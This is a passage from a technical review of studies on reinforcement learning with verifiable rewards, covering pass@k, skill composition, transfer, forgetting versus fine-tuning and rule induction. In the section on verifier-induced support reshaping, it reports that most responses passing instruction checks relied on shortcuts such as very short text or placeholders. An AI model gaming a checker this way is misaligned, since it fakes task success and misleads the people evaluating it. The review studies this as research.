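| Graph colouring, hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| One-dimensional grid puzzles | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
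| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

On the dice problems, the base model solved none with 4 attempts, 20% with 64 and all of them with 8,192. ProRL solved them all with 32. A study that stopped at 64 attempts would have wrongly counted four fifths of these problems as newly solvable. ProRL needed hundreds of times fewer attempts than the base model to solve them all, which for most users is as useful as a new ability.

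At the budgets tested, the cases of real expansion are graph colouring with 20 vertices, the one-dimensional grid puzzles and Boxnet, a planning task. Boxnet is the most convincing because ProRL's lead over the base model stayed near 15 percentage points up to 16,384 attempts. On the 20-vertex graphs, the base model was catching up quickly when sampling stopped.

The original claims may be exaggerated because of how answers were formatted. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym data and had learned the format its checker expected, while the base model often gave correct answers in a form that the checker rejected, such as a fraction written in typesetting code. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and accepted more formats before making these comparisons. They suggest that the remaining expansion comes either from following the format better or from combining partly reliable skills into complete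 solutions, but they did not test which.

### Learning to combine skills

Artificial tasks let researchers control which skills a model has before RLVR. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model individual functions that transform a string of letters. RLVR on problems that combined two functions then taught it to handle unseen pairs. It also raised accuracy from near zero to about 30% on combinations of three functions and to about 15% on combinations of four, although training had included neither. The ability carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual skills. Training the model to imitate correct responses to the same problems had none of these effects.

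In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe studied how such combinations form. They pretrained a small model on chains of symbol replacements, so they knew exactly what it had seen, and then rewarded only correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at single replacements, then began to merge several into one valid shortcut, which it reused on other problems. When they instead fine-tuned the model on its own correct responses, it improved early but then stalled, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. After training with GRPO, it found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training.

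Other studies report gains on tasks where the base model never succeeded at all:

- In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B failed every problem in a family of programming puzzles with 128 attempts each. After RLVR in several stages, it solved all 100 test problems. If the researchers drew exactly 128 responses to each of the 100, the base model's average success rate was probably below one in 4,000.
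- In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images never solved a maze with two turns in up to 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved about 10% of them.

Combining skills also helps on more ordinary problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that solving one required the answer to the other. Compared with RLVR on separate problems, training on these pairs raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. These are averages over single attempts, so they show that the models combined skills more reliably, but the models may already have been able to combine them. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that RLVR in Countdown carried over to problems with more numbers and to expressions with unfamiliar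 structures. The models remained weak on expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

### When combinations have to come from examples

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026), a workshop poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reached the opposite conclusion about composition. In its task, a model saw examples of coloured input and output grids and had to write a short program that transformed one into the other, using a language with 119 basic operations. Before any training, the model solved none of the problems in 64 attempts.

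Fine-tuning taught the models to combine two operations, but only when the examples required it. Some examples had a shortcut, meaning that a single operation gave the same result. For instance, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is one operation in this language. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 0.6% of the two-step problems after training on programs with shortcuts, and 18.3% after training on programs without them. In a series with increasing numbers of such examples, success rose steadily from zero to 33.6% with 250 examples.

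GRPO added little. Success on two-step problems stayed at zero when GRPO started from a model fine-tuned only on single operations. When the starting model could already combine operations, GRPO added 2.1 percentage points with 64 attempts and nothing with 256 or more. Success on three-step and four-step programs did not improve. Even fine-tuning on 500 three-step examples raised success only from 1.0% to 10.6% on three-step programs and from 1.4% to 2.4% on four-step programs.

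Ma and Anand may disagree with Yuan and colleagues partly because their tasks differed. Yuan and colleagues' model had to carry out a given combination of functions, whereas Ma and Anand's had to discover which operations to combine. With 119 operations there are 14,161 ordered pairs, before excluding those whose types do not match. A model that has never combined operations is unlikely to find the right pair in a small group of responses, so it will probably earn no reward for combining them.

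In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested this explanation in three small models. Each test problem applied two operations to a five-digit string, using both at least once in a sequence of two to four steps. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. After fine-tuning, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own. Some versions of the models also learned from 100 examples of combinations. Qu then trained every version with GRPO for the same 150 steps.

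| Model | Examples of combinations | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 before | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6% | 45% | 18% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 5% | 31% | 7% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 48% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 55% | 98% | 63% | 99% |

Knowing both operations was not enough for the two Qwen models. A hundred examples gave them occasional successes, and RLVR then raised pass@64 as well as pass@1. Gemma improved without any examples. Qu found that before training, it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these few successes were apparently enough. A model that scores zero on a test can therefore still find successes in training.

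*Select and Improve* (2026) found the same dependence on examples in finite-field arithmetic problems, where each part uses the result of the one before. When the model was first fine-tuned on two-part examples, RLVR extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without such examples, RLVR brought no improvement, even though the model had the individual skills.

The training problems must also require combining the skills. *OMEGA* (2025) used RLVR to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed on problems that needed both. This training never rewarded combining the skills, so the result does not conflict with Yuan and colleagues'. Transfer seems to work better in the other direction, since training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills in *Compositional Reasoning in Language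 Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026).

Together, these experiments suggest that RLVR can teach a model new combinations of skills if the model trains on problems that require them and succeeds at least occasionally. If it never succeeds, fine-tuning or easier problems have to provide the first successes. The evidence comes mostly from small models and artificial tasks, where researchers can list the skills involved, but there is no agreed list for ordinary mathematics.

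### Finishing, reliability and reach

Released models can also score higher simply because they finish their answers more often. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) separated this effect from others in 20 trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all of which came from models that already wrote long chains of reasoning. Each model gave eight responses to every problem in the physics and mathematics sets.

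Let *fin* be the share of responses that finish within the token limit, and *acc* the share of finished responses that are correct. Pass@1 is *fin* times *acc*, so a change in pass@1 has two parts:

finishing = (fin after − fin before) × acc after

reliability = fin before × (acc after − acc before)

Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its responses and gets half of those right, while its trained version finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right. Pass@1 rises from 30% to 54%. Of those 24 percentage points, 18 come from finishing more responses and 6 from getting more of the finished ones right.

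A third term, reach, covers problems that a model leaves unsolved, which here means that it finished all eight responses and got all eight wrong. If n is the number of problems, then

reach = (A − B) / n

where A is the sum of the trained model's success rates on the problems that the base model left unsolved, and B is the sum of the base model's success rates on the problems that the trained model left unsolved. Subtracting B allows for luck, since either model can miss a problem eight times by chance. Shan Yang adjusts the other two terms so that all three add up exactly to the change in pass@1.

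With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, which cut off many of the base models' responses, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. At the limits the developers used in training, the average gain on physics was 2.6 percentage points from reliability, 1.7 from finishing and 0.3 from reach. All of ProRL v2's gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing. Reach contributed at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four problem sets, and longer training did not predict a larger contribution.

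Shan Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The base model got 56 more attempts at each of 121 of them and solved 87. Of the other 34, fresh samples from both models eliminated 22, and in 9 the answers differed only in form, which left 3. Yang checked the remaining 23 of the 144 by reading them, without further sampling, and added 2. In total, 5 of the 144 wins (3.5%) held up, and 2 of those were by ProRL v2.

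Eight failures are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, since its success rate could still be as high as 31%. Most of the apparent new solutions disappeared after the extra attempts. But the definition of reach can also hide new solutions in two ways. Reach is a net figure, so it can be close to zero when a model gains and loses many problems. It also excludes any problem on which the base model left even one response unfinished. Excluded problems that the base model never got right accounted for about a tenth of the gain for most recipes, and a third for those whose base models often ran out of tokens. Even with a limit of 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of these problems that the trained models got right. Counting them all as unsolved by the base model would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points, while the other models checked would stay below 2.

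In a further test, language models compared correct derivations from the trained models with failed ones from the base models and listed steps that only the trained model had used. A human reader confirmed ten of these steps in a random sample, and nine of the ten also appeared in other responses from the base model. Training therefore seems to seldom add new steps, though it could still lead a model to combine familiar steps in ways the base model never does.

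### Proofs of open mathematical problems

All these studies use problems with known answers. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous unsolved problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's model. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Both companies use RLVR as one stage of training, so systems trained partly with RLVR can produce results that they could not have copied from their training data.

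This does not settle whether RLVR supplied the ability. The dispute is about what a trained model can do that its own base model cannot, and base models were improving at the same time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, November 2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a base model predicts text, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Alpöge's project also relied on human guidance, OpenAI's relied on very large numbers of attempts, and both used software that checks proofs.

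A proof checker can make long solutions achievable, just as more reliable steps can. In the 40-step example, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time almost never completes the whole chain without help. If a checker rejects every wrong step and the model tries again, it needs only about 57 single-step attempts on average to finish. So when a model trained with RLVR solves a long problem using a checker, RLVR may have made the individual steps more reliable, or the search may have made up for unreliable ones. Measuring how much RLVR contributed would require giving the base model the same tools, guidance and number of attempts.

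## How verifiable-reward training transfers to unfamiliar tasks

Most of the tests so far resemble the problems that the models trained on. A task can be unfamiliar in at least six ways:

- **Another domain:** a model trained on mathematics answers questions about contracts.
- **More reasoning steps:** a model that has practised one or two replacements in a row has to carry out three.
- **Longer inputs:** the steps stay the same, but the string to transform has seven characters instead of five or six.
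- **New symbols for known ideas:** a model that can sort a list in Python has to do it in an obscure programming language. In 2025, Improbable AI Lab found that most models of the time scored near zero on this kind of task, even with the syntax explained in the prompt.
- **New combinations of skills:** a model that can rotate a string and replace its characters has to do both.
- **Another verifier:** a model rewarded for correct final answers now has to satisfy a program that checks the length or format of its response.

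### Overlap with pretraining

In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested four of these differences (more steps, longer inputs, new symbols and new combinations) on models whose training data they fully controlled. The 45-million-parameter models learned two operations on short strings. Traversal replaces each character according to a fixed table, and shift moves the first character to the end. The researchers pretrained each model on 67 million examples, gave it supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 familiar ones, and then trained it with GRPO on 1,000 examples that were either all familiar or all unfamiliar.

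The researchers varied how much of the pretraining data came from the unfamiliar task. The table shows how many percentage points GRPO then added to accuracy on that task, mostly in runs that trained on it directly.

| Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar task | Gain with no exposure in pretraining | Largest gain | Exposure at the largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 steps | 3 steps | 0 | 39 | 33.3% |
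| 2 and 3 steps | 1 step | 6 | 36 | 33.3% |
| 5 and 6 characters | 7 characters | 0 | 21 | 12.5% |
| Original symbols | Alternative symbols | 0 | 30 | 25% |
| Each operation alone | Shift, then traversal | 0 | 6 | 5% |
| Each operation alone | Traversal, then shift | 0 | 10 | 2.5% |

Ni and colleagues conclude that GRPO only reweights what the base model already has and does not help with tasks missing from pretraining. The second row is an exception. The models had never seen one-step tasks and scored zero on them, but GRPO raised their accuracy by 6 points, probably because every longer task contains single steps. The zeros in the other rows fit Qu's finding that RLVR has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. However, the runs used only 1,000 training examples, so these zeros do not show that a longer run would also fail.

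The gains on combined operations are small because the models needed so little help. When combinations made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, accuracy was already 75% before GRPO. The exponential tilt predicts this pattern of small gains at both extremes. It adds most when the base model's success rate is

1 / (1 + exp(1/(2β)))

At β = 0.25 this is about 0.12, which the tilt raises to 0.88. At β = 0.1 it is below 0.01, so the formula gives no fixed minimum skill level that a model needs before RLVR can help.

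When GRPO trained only on familiar tasks, transfer to an unfamiliar task depended on how close the tasks were. Training on two-step tasks improved three-step accuracy, but training on one-step tasks did not. Training with the original symbols lowered accuracy with the alternative ones, although the underlying task was identical. A model with 0.5 billion parameters also failed to transfer between the two sets of symbols.

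Ni and colleagues found similarly uneven gains in ordinary language models. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 31.2 points on MATH-500 but by only 5.2 on PharmDB, a set of questions about drugs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 1.4 points on MATH-500 and 16.7 on PharmDB. Different pretraining data could explain this, but the developers have not published enough about it for anyone to check.

### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

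Several controlled comparisons favour RLVR over supervised fine-tuning. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one using GRPO, with a reward for correct answers, and the other to imitate correct responses from the larger Qwen3-32B. The table gives both versions' scores in percent.

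| Test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (detecting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

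Fine-tuning and RLVR improved the model's mathematics, science and planning about equally. Fine-tuning also made the model much worse at other tasks, while RLVR improved on the base model in every row of the table.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for the cause of this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method to compare models that reached the same accuracy on the new task. Of these, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their performance on unrelated tests, even without a KL penalty.

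The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base and trained models, measured on the new task alone. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment, regardless of training method, and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence small because it trains on responses that the model already gives. Training on these responses makes RLVR unlikely to find rare solutions, but it also helps protect the model's other skills.

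Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce forgetting if its examples are close to what the model would write. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence from the original model. A model fine-tuned on those labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Another model, fine-tuned on responses from a model trained with reinforcement learning, matched its balance of learning and forgetting.

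Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons also gave fine-tuning too little data. RLVR typically learns from eight responses each time it visits a problem, while fine-tuning often gets one. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of other reasoning tasks. RLVR raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct response per problem matched RLVR on mathematics but raised the average on the other tasks by less.

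The gap shrank as they added data:

- With about 39,000 correct responses, as many as RLVR had used, fine-tuning came close to RLVR on the other tasks.
- With another 98,000 or so responses that had wrong final answers, it roughly equalled RLVR. The wrong responses may help because many of their intermediate steps are sound.
- With the same total, but 90% of the responses from the RLVR-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, it did better than RLVR.

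The best result still depended on RLVR, since an RLVR-trained model wrote most of the examples. Answer format may also distort the averages. Several of the models fine-tuned on one response per problem scored about 1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where random guessing would score around 10%, so the scoring program probably couldn't read many of their answers.

Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they include rare methods. A language model labelled the methods in the training responses and found 138, most of them rare. As the dataset grew, it covered more of the rare methods, and the fine-tuned models used these methods more often and solved more problems outside mathematics with them. If this is right, a model that loses rare approaches may do worse mainly on unfamiliar tasks.

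Many developers use RLVR after fine-tuning, so how much it adds matters more in practice than which method is better. Two recent measurements differ widely. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026), a small study with 60 GRPO steps, found no detectable gain on familiar tasks and a gain of 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones (95% confidence interval: 0.02 to 0.68). The fine-tuned model tended to repeat the same error in every sample, which left GRPO little to learn from. In visual reasoning, *VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports a larger gain on tasks outside the training set, from 0.328 after fine-tuning to 0.377 after RLVR.

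### From one domain to another

The results are less favourable when trained models are compared with their base models. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested 14 released models against their base models on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general reasoning (including law, finance and medicine). The trained models gained an average of 3.57 points in the domains they had trained on and lost an average of 1.48 points in the others, where individual results ranged from a loss of 27.9 points to a gain of 46.3. The 14 included a chat model and an instruction-following model, so not all of them are typical of RLVR.

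Hu and colleagues then ran a more controlled experiment, training three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain (mathematics, programming or general reasoning). None of the three improved significantly on the other two domains taken together. Training on mathematics or programming hurt general reasoning, though mathematics training improved programming. Training on general reasoning improved mathematics but lowered the average score on general reasoning itself, perhaps because skills in one specialist subject help little with another.

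Studies from 2026 confirm that transfer depends on which domain is used for training and which for testing, but they disagree about how much training on mathematics helps in other domains. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports statistical bounds on accuracy rather than plain test scores, and found an improvement over the base model in nine of twelve pairs of training and test domains. Mathematics was the best training domain. Its largest gain was 25.9 points on general reasoning, where Hu and colleagues had found a loss. The worst result was a loss of 4.0 points on mathematics after training on database queries. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that the pattern of gains varied sharply with the training domain, and uses estimates of transfer to decide which domain to train on next.

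A model can improve at mathematics without training on mathematics problems. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with a learned reward model instead of a verifier, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as RLVR on mathematics did. Open-ended tasks, however, improved only with a reward model. Some of what RLVR adds therefore seems to be general, such as a tendency to reason before answering, and a model that already has this tendency would gain less from RLVR.

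### Another verifier

All these comparisons use average success on a single attempt. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, also measured success over 32 attempts (best@32, the same measure as pass@32), and the two measures moved in opposite directions. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on instructions that a program can check, such as length limits or required keywords.

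| Test | Model | Change in pass@1, in points | Change in best@32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Qwen3-8B-Base | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| IFEval | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| IFBench | Qwen3-8B-Base | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| IFBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +1.6 | −3.7 |

IFEval has 541 prompts, so a fall of 9.8 points means the model succeeded at least once on about 53 fewer prompts. On prompts where the base model sometimes succeeded, the trained model had moved towards always succeeding or always failing, much as Yang found that models locked onto a wrong answer on some problems. A prompt with 32 failures could still have a success rate as high as 9%, but later training on instructions would rarely produce a success on it.

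Training with one verifier changes which successful outputs remain common enough for another verifier to reward, an effect Wei and colleagues call verifier-induced support reshaping. All four comparisons gave consistent results, but each model was trained only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Training in the reverse direction, on checkable instructions, did more damage. The models' success on AIME problems fell at every number of attempts from 4 to 32. On a fixed set of mathematics prompts, the share that the models failed on every attempt rose from 20.3% to 64.1%. The models had switched from working through a problem to stating an answer at once, and "Answer" became their most likely first word. The base models had assigned that word average probabilities of only 1.9% and 0.4%.

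The instruction-trained models still had much of their mathematical ability. When the researchers forced them to start with an opening that leads into step-by-step work, best@32 rose for both models on AIME and MATH-500. A weak verifier was also part of the problem. Among responses that passed the instruction checks at the end of training, 73.5% relied on shortcuts such as very short text or placeholders. A verifier that rewarded useful answers might have done less harm.

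Wei and colleagues then trained models with both verifiers in turn. Starting from the instruction-trained model, 20 steps of mathematics training changed the results on the mathematics prompts as follows:

| Result on a prompt | Before | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Sometimes right | 33.6% | 1.6% |
| Always right | 0.8% | 47.7% |

GRPO gets a learning signal only from prompts the model answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others (the middle row), and almost none were left. Successful training also empties that row, because the model comes to answer those prompts correctly every time. The clearer sign of damage is that the model still failed half the prompts on every attempt. That share fell to 11.7% when mathematics training started from the base model. The run was short, at twenty steps, and the step-by-step openings had not returned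 by the end.

When instruction training came after mathematics training, it erased much of the gain in mathematics. A KL penalty of 0.12 largely preserved that gain but gave the smallest improvement in instruction following. None of the penalties Wei and colleagues tried largely preserved the gain while improving instruction following more.

### Reading the results together

Many of these findings are compatible once we account for which model RLVR is compared with. RLVR can beat fine-tuning by a wide margin because fine-tuning lowered the model's scores. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the RLVR-trained model scored 27.7 points higher than the fine-tuned model on IFEval, but only 0.8 points higher than the base model. The other 26.9 points came from the fine-tuned model's decline. On HaluEval, that decline accounts for 33.4 points of the 38.4-point lead. In programming, more than half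 of the lead was a gain over the base model.

Results also depend on the number of attempts. On IFEval, both Huan and colleagues and Wei and colleagues found that mathematics training slightly or moderately improved single-attempt performance. Only Wei and colleagues counted successes over 32 attempts, and there the base model did better. The evidence that RLVR forgets less therefore mostly concerns typical responses and does not rule out a loss of rare ones. If RLVR and fine-tuned models were compared over 32 attempts on unfamiliar domains, either could do better.

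Differences between the starting models probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. Huan and colleagues began with a model that had only been pretrained. It scored 10% on simple questions in conversation, so learning to give usable answers could raise its score a lot. Hu and colleagues' three runs began with a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's responses. Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, which are small by the standards of late 2026.

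### Which behaviour a context brings out

A model can also fail on an unfamiliar task that it can do, if training has selected a behaviour that works only in the training context. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models to show this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. An earlier version appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations as *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*. A policy here is a complete way of responding to prompts, and a conditional policy behaves differently in different contexts.

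Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to respond as one of two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt begins with "Distribution: A" and refuses when it begins with "Distribution: B". Bob does the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model introduced itself as Alice about as often as Bob under either label.

The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on prompts with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to call itself Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B, although the questions were identical. Training had included no prompts with label B, so the drop came entirely from a preference for Alice that carried over to every prompt. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

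The mathematics resembles Liu's model of strategies but applies to whole policies. A policy's behaviour outside the training prompts does not affect its weight. The effect also appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when the two policies differed in the language of their reasoning instead of a name. But the researchers put these policies into the models deliberately, so the experiment shows that training can work this way, not how often it does. They also caution that natural failures may look quite different.

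Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, found a more natural example. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to invert functions on strings of digits. Given a function's code and an output, the model had to find two different inputs that produce that output. Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5. An output digit of 3 can then come only from 3 or 8, so the model can derive an input with one small step per digit. If it guesses whole strings instead, each guess has a 1 in 625 chance of being right with four digits, and about 1 in 10 million with ten.

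On new functions of the familiar kind, the trained model used derivation 85% of the time and reached about 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 80% on tasks that required more inputs. When the outputs were longer, or the input and output differed in length, the model derived its answer less than half the time and otherwise guessed, even though derivation suited these harder tasks too. Accuracy dropped to 6% when the input and output differed in length. Most failures were long lists of guesses that reached the token limit.

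The model seems to choose its method early. A simple classifier could predict the method better than chance from the model's internal state at the start of its reasoning, before it had analysed the function.

Pang and Wang largely restored derivation by using functions with exactly one valid input for half the training tasks, such as adding 3 to every digit and dropping the carry. These tasks were less like the harder tests, which ask for several inputs, and were not clearly more difficult. But the model used derivation nearly twice as often on the harder tests, and its accuracy rose substantially. Further experiments suggested that these gains did not come mainly from more varied or more difficult training tasks. When three quarters of the tasks had one valid input, the model used derivation even more but was less accurate, because it made more arithmetic errors and had less practice at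 finding several inputs.

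## Why large hypothesis spaces could expose a narrowed model

Pang and Wang gave their model a function and asked for inputs that produce a given output. In rule induction, the solver sees only inputs and outputs and has to work out the rule. A few examples usually fit a very large number of rules, so success depends on which ones the solver tends to propose. Because RLVR changes what a model tends to propose, rule induction is a natural place to look for harm from narrowing.

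### One puzzle, many rules

The best-known tests of rule induction come from ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence), a benchmark series François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver must produce the output grid for a new input. Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, describe a puzzle in which grey lines divide a black grid into regions, each with a single coloured pixel at its centre. In the output, each region is a solid colour that depends on its pixel. A blue pixel produces a pink region, red produces orange, green produces cyan and yellow produces purple.

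Most people would say that the centre pixel determines the colour of its region. But other rules produce the same outputs:

- Use the region's only coloured pixel, wherever it is.
- Use the region's most common colour other than black.
- Add five to the number of the centre pixel's colour. The puzzle files store colours as digits, with blue as 1 and pink as 6, red as 2 and orange as 7, and so on.

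The rules can give different outputs on other inputs. If a coloured pixel sat off-centre, the first rule on the list would still use it, but a rule about the centre would not. An empty region might stay black or turn grey, depending on the rule, because black is 0 and grey is 5. A wrong rule can still produce the right grid for the test input, but the examples don't guarantee that it will.

If a solver starts with a million wrong rules and each example independently eliminates 90% of those left, 1,000 wrong rules still fit after three examples. Real examples often eliminate many of the same rules, which leaves even more. In the puzzle above, every coloured pixel is at the centre of its region, so ten more examples like these would not eliminate the rules that ignore position.

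The solver therefore needs a preference among the rules that fit. If it considers the right rule w times as likely as the average wrong survivor, its chance of picking the right one is

w / (w + 1,000)

With no preference (w = 1), the chance is about 0.1%. It reaches 50% at w = 1,000 and 99% at w = 100,000. People seem to share strong preferences of this kind with the puzzles' designers. Joffe and Eliasmith cite an estimate of 85% for human performance on the original benchmark, and two experts between them solved every task.

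A programmer can also specify the preference explicitly. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a solver that uses no neural networks and looks for the rule that best compresses the examples. A rule that lists the example outputs fits them perfectly, but it is as long as the outputs, so the solver favours a short rule about centre pixels. In a language model, the preference is part of the output distribution, which RLVR changes by training on problems that may be unrelated to coloured grids.

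### The cost of proposing a rare rule

If a model proposes the right rule with probability p per response, the number of responses n needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once comes from setting 1 − (1 − p)^n equal to 0.95:

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

This is about 300 responses at p = 0.01 and about 30,000 at p = 0.0001. If each response takes 5,000 tokens, the total for a single puzzle rises from 1.5 million tokens to 150 million.

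Liu's two strategies show how a change of task can expose this drawback. Training reduced strategy B's weight from 0.2 to 0.0046, which did limited damage because only a tenth of the training problems needed B. Suppose half the problems in a new set need A and half need B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
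| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The models score the same on a single attempt because the two weights always add up to 1 and each applies to half of the problems. If more than half of the problems needed A, the trained model would score higher, and if fewer did, it would score lower. An evaluation that reports only pass@1 could therefore show no harm on a task where, for the problems that need B, the trained model needs about 650 attempts to do as well as the base model does with 14.

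The trained model's most frequent strategy still solves half of the problems when there are only two strategies, but it may solve almost none in a larger hypothesis space. Suppose there are 101 possible rules, each equally likely to be correct. The base model proposes one rule with probability 0.5 and each of the other 100 with probability 0.005. Training raises the first probability to 0.99 and lowers each of the others to 0.0001. Both models have a pass@1 of about 1%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 40% of the problems and the trained model about 2%.

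These numbers are invented, and they assume that training never makes the right rule more likely. It often does, because many of a base model's candidates are useless. Suppose 90% of them contradict the examples or are not valid programs, and the right rule makes up 1% of the rest. The right rule then has a probability of 0.001, and finding it takes about 3,000 responses. If training removes the useless candidates and keeps the others in proportion, the probability rises to 0.01 and finding the rule takes about 300 responses. In this example, training makes the right rule harder to find only if it also cuts that rule's share of the usable candidates by more than a factor of ten.

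In Zhou and Li's PPO run on Countdown, solution coverage rose while the model learned to write valid answers, then fell as it converged on a few openings.

### The brittleness argument

The argument that RLVR makes a model brittle on tasks like these has four premises:

1. Training concentrates probability on fewer kinds of response.
2. It favours the kinds that suit the training problems.
3. The model goes on favouring them when the task changes.
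4. The rule or method that the new task needs is among those that lost probability.

There is good evidence that RLVR concentrates a model's outputs, even among correct responses. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured the diversity of correct responses from two Qwen2.5 models in three ways on six mathematics tests. Training with DPH-RL, a form of RLVR designed to preserve diversity, reduced diversity in all 36 comparisons with the starting models. Losing useless candidates cannot explain the drop, because the measurements excluded wrong answers.

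Reinforcement learning does not always concentrate a model's outputs. *Re:Form* (2025) used it to train models to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program does. Without a KL penalty or a term that rewards entropy, the trained models wrote less varied specifications than a model given only supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers added both terms and dropped the reward for passing verification, the model wrote more varied specifications than any other they compared. They measured variety by how widely the specifications spread in a numerical representation of their meaning, so some of the added variety may have been useless.

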